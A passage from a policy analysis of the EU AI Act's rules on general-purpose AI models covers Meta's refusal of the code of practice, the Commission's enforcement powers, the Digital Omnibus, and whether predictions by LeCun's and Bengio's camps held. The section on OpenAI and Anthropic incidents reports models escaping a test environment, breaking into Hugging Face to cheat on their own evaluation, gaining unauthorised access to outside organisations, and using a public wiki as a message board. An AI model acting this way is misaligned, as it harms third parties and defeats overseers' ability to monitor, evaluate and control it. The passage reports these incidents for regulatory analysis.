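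The charge is stronger against the June 2023 letter, which LeCun signed while he worked for Meta. Its signatories wanted the law to set broad principles and experts to work out the details with industry, which fairly describes how the code was written. Anyone who held that view in 2023 could consistently object to the code's contents in 2025, but not to the method they had recommended.

A company might still reasonably accept a code without sanctions, like the one the three governments proposed, and refuse one backed by fines. Meta's conduct in 2026 partly fits this explanation. In September it signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, under self-regulation.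 Independent checks were the part of the EU code that most clearly went beyond the Act, so Meta agreed to something close to what it had refused in the EU, where a regulator could have enforced it.

But about two months earlier Meta had signed another EU code, on marking AI-generated content. That code also supports binding duties in the Act, in this case to tell people when they are looking at something a machine made. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, remarked that Meta had opposed European rules on ideological grounds and had evidently been persuaded. That reads too much into the signing, since labelling images on Instagram is much less intrusive than letting outsiders test a model before release. The signing does show that Meta will accept a European code backed by law when the contents suit it, which suggests that it objects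 to particular measures in the other code more than to codes as such.

### LeCun and the decision

No public evidence connects LeCun to the refusal. Kaplan, who announced it, runs Meta's relations with governments, and LeCun has said nothing publicly about the code. The only link is that both warned that European rules would hurt the companies building on models, a point already in the June 2023 letter. But Kaplan used none of LeCun's more distinctive arguments, about the freedom of research, the concentration of power or the diversity of AI assistants.

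LeCun's influence inside the company was also shrinking. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was rebuilding Meta's AI work around Alexandr Wang, whom he recruited by buying a $14 billion stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). The refusal protected the language models that Wang's unit was about to build, a kind of model LeCun regards as a dead end. He may well have agreed with the decision, but no evidence shows that he shaped it.

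### Meta's position since

Meta could still sign, since the Commission set no deadline, but it was not on the list of signatories in September 2026. One of its reasons, the difficulty of keeping safeguards on published weights, matters less now that it keeps its strongest models closed. The first Muse Spark was closed when it came out in April 2026, as Constantin reported in September, though Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It has also opened a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

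In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Wang said matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work. Developers can use it only through Meta's own services, and the company has not said whether it will publish the weights. If Wang is right, Muse Wonder belongs to the Act's upper tier, which includes models that match the most advanced ones and has no open-source exemption. Meta would then have all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 once it places the model on the EU market, whether or not it publishes the weights. Constantin treated the choice about weights as deciding Meta's duties under the Act, but it would affect them only for a smaller model.

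On 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU release of its Muse agent (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*). Muse Wonder powers the agent's paid tier.

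## Have the rules had the effects each side predicted?

In an industry letter in June 2023, LeCun and his co-signatories warned that the Parliament's draft would drive companies and capital out of Europe. Later critics, including Meta, added that Europeans would miss out on the best models and that open models would suffer. Bengio and his co-signatories expected the heavy duties to fall on fewer than 20 firms, voluntary promises to fall short, and compliance to become a sign of trustworthiness.

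There is little evidence so far. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The final Act was also much lighter than the draft LeCun's side attacked in 2023, so if their predictions failed, the reason may only be that the law changed.

| Prediction | Who made it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
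|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors would leave Europe | LeCun's side | Mostly against; too early to judge slower growth |
| Europeans would lose access to the best models | LeCun's side | Some losses, but mainly for other reasons |
| Open models would suffer | LeCun's side | Mixed, with the main test still to come |
| Costs would be disproportionate | LeCun's side | Cannot yet tell |
| Fewer than 20 firms would carry the heavy duties | Bengio's side | Probably still true, but unlikely to last |
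| Self-regulation would fall short | Bengio's side | Mostly in favour |
| Compliance would become a mark of trust | Bengio's side | Cannot yet tell |

### Enforcement since August 2026

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the four articles that give the Commission its powers over model providers. So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies it has questioned most publicly.

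| Article | Power | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests in October and November |
| 92 | Test a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

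The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers. Before ordering anything under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, and it can turn any promises the company makes there into binding commitments.

The team that would use these powers is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that the AI Office had over 140 staff, with more than 40 in its safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Bengio and the other safety chairs had asked for 100 staff in that unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported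 that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The AI Office began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia on 24 August, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

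These letters are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said some providers had received no letter because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report about it. Days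 later researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

The Commission's tone hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen reported, and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October it sent both companies requests about the incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarizing a Euronews report.

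In November it asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted later that month.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Euronews's use of the word "investigating" in October was therefore legally premature.

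A formal case would have to overcome the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers doubted in October that the Act covered the incidents, because both companies were testing models at the time. One possible answer for the Commission is that Article 2(8), as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a product outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an escape.

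A better argument is that the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. Stan described one of the escaped OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so this argument may depend largely on whether OpenAI was already selling that version when it escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission wins on that ground, LeCun's complaint that the Act regulates research will be more accurate than it was in 2024. If it loses, the Act will leave a gap in the area where Bengio's fears about loss of control are most relevant.

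### How the Commission has treated Meta

Meta refused to sign the code and has faced no publicly known penalty. The Commission had said that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information. Cornelißen reported that the August letters went mainly to companies without an informal dialogue with the AI Office, but it is not known whether Meta received one. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked.

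Borak named Meta's models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's in connection with recent hacking incidents, but the public questions in October and November went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code of practice. The Commission may have judged their cases more serious, or it may be dealing with Meta in private, so this doesn't show that it favours companies that stay out. Still, signing did not protect the two companies from public questions, and Meta, which refused to sign, has not yet faced visible trouble.

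### What the amending law changed

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its best-known effect for companies was to postpone the high-risk rules. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists eight main changes, none of which affects the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The wording of the research exclusions in Article 2 also stayed the same.

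For model providers, the change was in who supervises their products. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model inside it. It therefore supervises ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI models that run it, while a national authority would normally supervise a tutoring app that a start-up built on those models. The Office also takes over supervision of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

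The new law also clarifies the Office's powers to inspect companies remotely or on site, and lets it recover its costs when it establishes a breach. Firms with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets get lower caps on penalties and some simpler paperwork.

The EU has delayed the main rules on applications and kept the ones on models, nearly the reverse of what LeCun's side and the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked for in 2023. Practical problems probably influenced this more than any theory of risk. The high-risk rules were hard to apply because technical standards were missing, according to Orrick, whereas model providers already had the code of practice to work from.

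### Have companies and investors left?

The Act's model rules apply to providers wherever they are based, so a Paris company that moved to California would escape them only if it also gave up its European customers. The June 2023 letter mentioned companies leaving but did not explain how this would help them. Investors might still have preferred firms that did not depend on Europe for sales.

The best-known cases suggest that the rules have not driven AI companies and investors away from Europe. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as its lead investor. LeCun founded AMI Labs in Paris a few months later.

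These cases are evidence against a visible exodus, but they are a poor guide to the whole economy. Mistral and AMI Labs have famous founders and would have attracted money in many places. Some investors may also value a European supplier because they no longer want to rely on American ones, which has more to do with US policy than with the AI Act. There is no record of the companies that people decided not to found, and Europe had less venture capital than the United States long before the Act. A study could test for slower growth by comparing European AI start-ups before and after August 2025 with similar firms elsewhere.

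### Have Europeans lost access to the best models?

Europeans have gone without some AI products or got them late, but several laws were involved:

- Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 2023, after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions.
- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms.
- Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models in 2024, during its dispute with regulators over personal data.

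Meta put this last policy into its licences. The terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on the model. All three cases came before the AI Act's duties for models began. Meta may have expected those duties when it wrote the Llama 4 terms, but the dispute over data protection is more likely to have been the main reason.

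The largest loss of access came in June 2026, when the American government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a step no European rule required. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both.

Europeans could still lose access to models because of the AI Act, either through a recall order or because a provider holds back a risky feature to avoid one. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises European companies to list the loss of a model as a separate risk in their project plans. Regnier declined to say which versions of the advanced models were available in the EU. Companies can also delay a European launch without explaining why, so there may be more delays than are publicly known. Europeans have sometimes lacked access, as predicted, but the known cases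 provide little evidence that the Act's rules on models were the cause.

### Have open models suffered?

Several strong open-weight models appeared soon after the duties began. OpenAI published two, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, three days after the start date. In December 2025 Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence, which the Commission accepts as open-source. Chinese companies have continued to publish capable models.

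Meta is the example on the other side, because it kept the strongest Muse models closed. If the Act were the main reason, Meta would probably have treated Europe differently from the rest of the world, as it did with Llama 4. Instead it closed them everywhere. A law in one region can affect a worldwide release, since a developer can't reliably keep a downloadable file out of one continent, but Meta had already tried to do so through Llama 4's licence.

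Commercial reasons explain the change better. Mark Zuckerberg has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, as Constantin reported in October, and a company that spends that much has a strong reason to sell access to its best model. Zuckerberg has also signalled caution about publishing weights.

The Act will soon face a harder test with Chinese models, on which Europeans who want open weights largely depend. Providers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found only one such summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It found none from other Chinese companies with recent releases, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei. If a provider refuses the Commission's demand for a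 summary, the Commission could restrict its model in the EU. Europeans would still have the copies they had already downloaded, but companies might avoid building on them.

Some developers exclude the EU from their licences. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models do not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Tencent did not state a reason in the licences, and the AI Act can't be the only one, because Britain has no equivalent law. These exclusions can also add to European companies' legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. A small company would then have to document a model it did not train. If licences like Tencent's became common, LeCun's side would have a much stronger case that the Act harms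 open models.

### Have the costs been disproportionate?

The rules probably cost companies less in the first year than critics feared. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. The cost is hard to measure because companies rarely report what they spend on complying with one law, and legal bills for the AI Act often include work on data protection and copyright.

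In 2023, Stanford's researchers rated summarizing training data among the more expensive duties. Many companies have since published short, vague summaries, which must have cost little. These are weak evidence of what a good summary would cost, and the August requests suggest that the Commission will ask for better ones. For models with systemic risk, delay may be a greater burden than the expense of complying, but only the companies know how often they have postponed a release because of the Act.

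### Do fewer than 20 firms carry the heavy duties?

Bengio's side made this prediction about companies, not models. One company can release many models above the threshold, so the tens of models that MLex expected in April 2026 do not disprove it. The 30-odd companies that received letters in August do not disprove it either, because they included providers with only the light duties.

By a rough count, the prediction still seems to hold. The likely Western candidates for the upper tier are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Adding the seven Chinese companies that the Dublin researchers named, and Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 they also mentioned, brings the total to sixteen. Some of these companies may not have a model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market, and others not on the list, possibly NVIDIA or Cohere, may have one.

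The figure is close to 20, and the threshold is getting cheaper to cross. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at a realistic 40 percent of its top speed, needs about 7 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. At $2.50 an hour, roughly what such a chip cost to rent in 2025, the training run would cost about $17 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to that, but $17 million is far below the more than $100 million in capital that the signatories said in 2023 each regulated firm had.

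The prediction will therefore probably fail unless the Commission raises the threshold, as Bengio and his fellow chairs asked. The June signatories had warned about this kind of rigidity in the law.

### Did self-regulation fall short?

The year before August 2026 was close to an experiment on this question, because providers had legal duties but faced no penalties. France, Germany and Italy had proposed a similar arrangement for an observation period. The Dublin researchers searched for the training-data summaries that were due by then. They found 39 and thought that 20 more, about a third of the required total, were missing, not counting models whose deadline is in 2027.

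They graded 38 of the 39, giving mostly Cs for transparency and grades between C and D for usefulness. Many companies named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not the version they had used, so nobody could check which pages were in the training data. The official template includes a question about which websites a company crawled itself, but no provider listed specific ones. Some providers, such as Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so website owners can't block them. OpenAI published a summary for its GPT-5.6 Luna model but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

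The grades depend on the researchers' own reading of the template, and AIAL both studies accountability and campaigns for it. The template was also new, and some gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for Sol if it is only a modified version of Luna. But no grading is needed to see that a document is missing, and the Commission had reached a similar view when it wrote to developers that had published nothing.

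The experiment is not a pure test of self-regulation, because the companies knew that fines were coming. Companies that expected no fines would presumably have done less, which makes the result worse for the voluntary approach. Still, 39 summaries is a clear improvement on 2023, when Stanford's researchers found that leading providers rarely disclosed adequate information about their data. Legal duties seem to have had some effect even without penalties, though companies did less than the law required.

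The evidence on safety is less one-sided. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents before the AI Office could force them to, so voluntary openness had some value. But the Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the Graz wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Both companies had signed the code, but its commitments and their own frameworks did not prevent the break-ins.

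LeCun's side could fairly answer that a legal duty did not prevent them either, since Article 55 already applied to new models in July 2026, though without fines. The first formal case may help show whether a regulator with full powers would have made the companies build better test environments. The evidence so far supports the claim that voluntary measures fall short, but it does not establish that enforcement works better.

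### Is compliance a mark of trust?

Bengio and his co-signatories predicted in *Le Monde* that the Act would give Europe's model makers an advantage because customers would trust them more. Virkkunen similarly argued in autumn 2026 that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and the organisers of the November open letter to EU leaders claimed that full enforcement would benefit European companies. None of these statements is evidence that customers behave this way.

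Companies seem to see some value in appearing compliant. The European Commission's first list of signatories to the separate code on AI-generated content included more than 180 organisations, and the Dublin researchers complained that some providers had used their training summaries for marketing. But companies may sign mainly to satisfy regulators. Signing also doesn't distinguish European firms from their rivals, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the same code as Mistral.

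Compliance is also a weak mark of trustworthiness as long as nobody outside the Commission can tell a thorough provider from a careless one. A buyer who reads two vague training summaries learns little about which company to trust. Enforcement could change that, since a fine or a published finding against one provider would make a clean record more valuable to its competitors. Evidence that compliance wins customers would include a hospital or bank choosing a supplier because of its record under the Act, or public buyers requiring a good record in their tenders.
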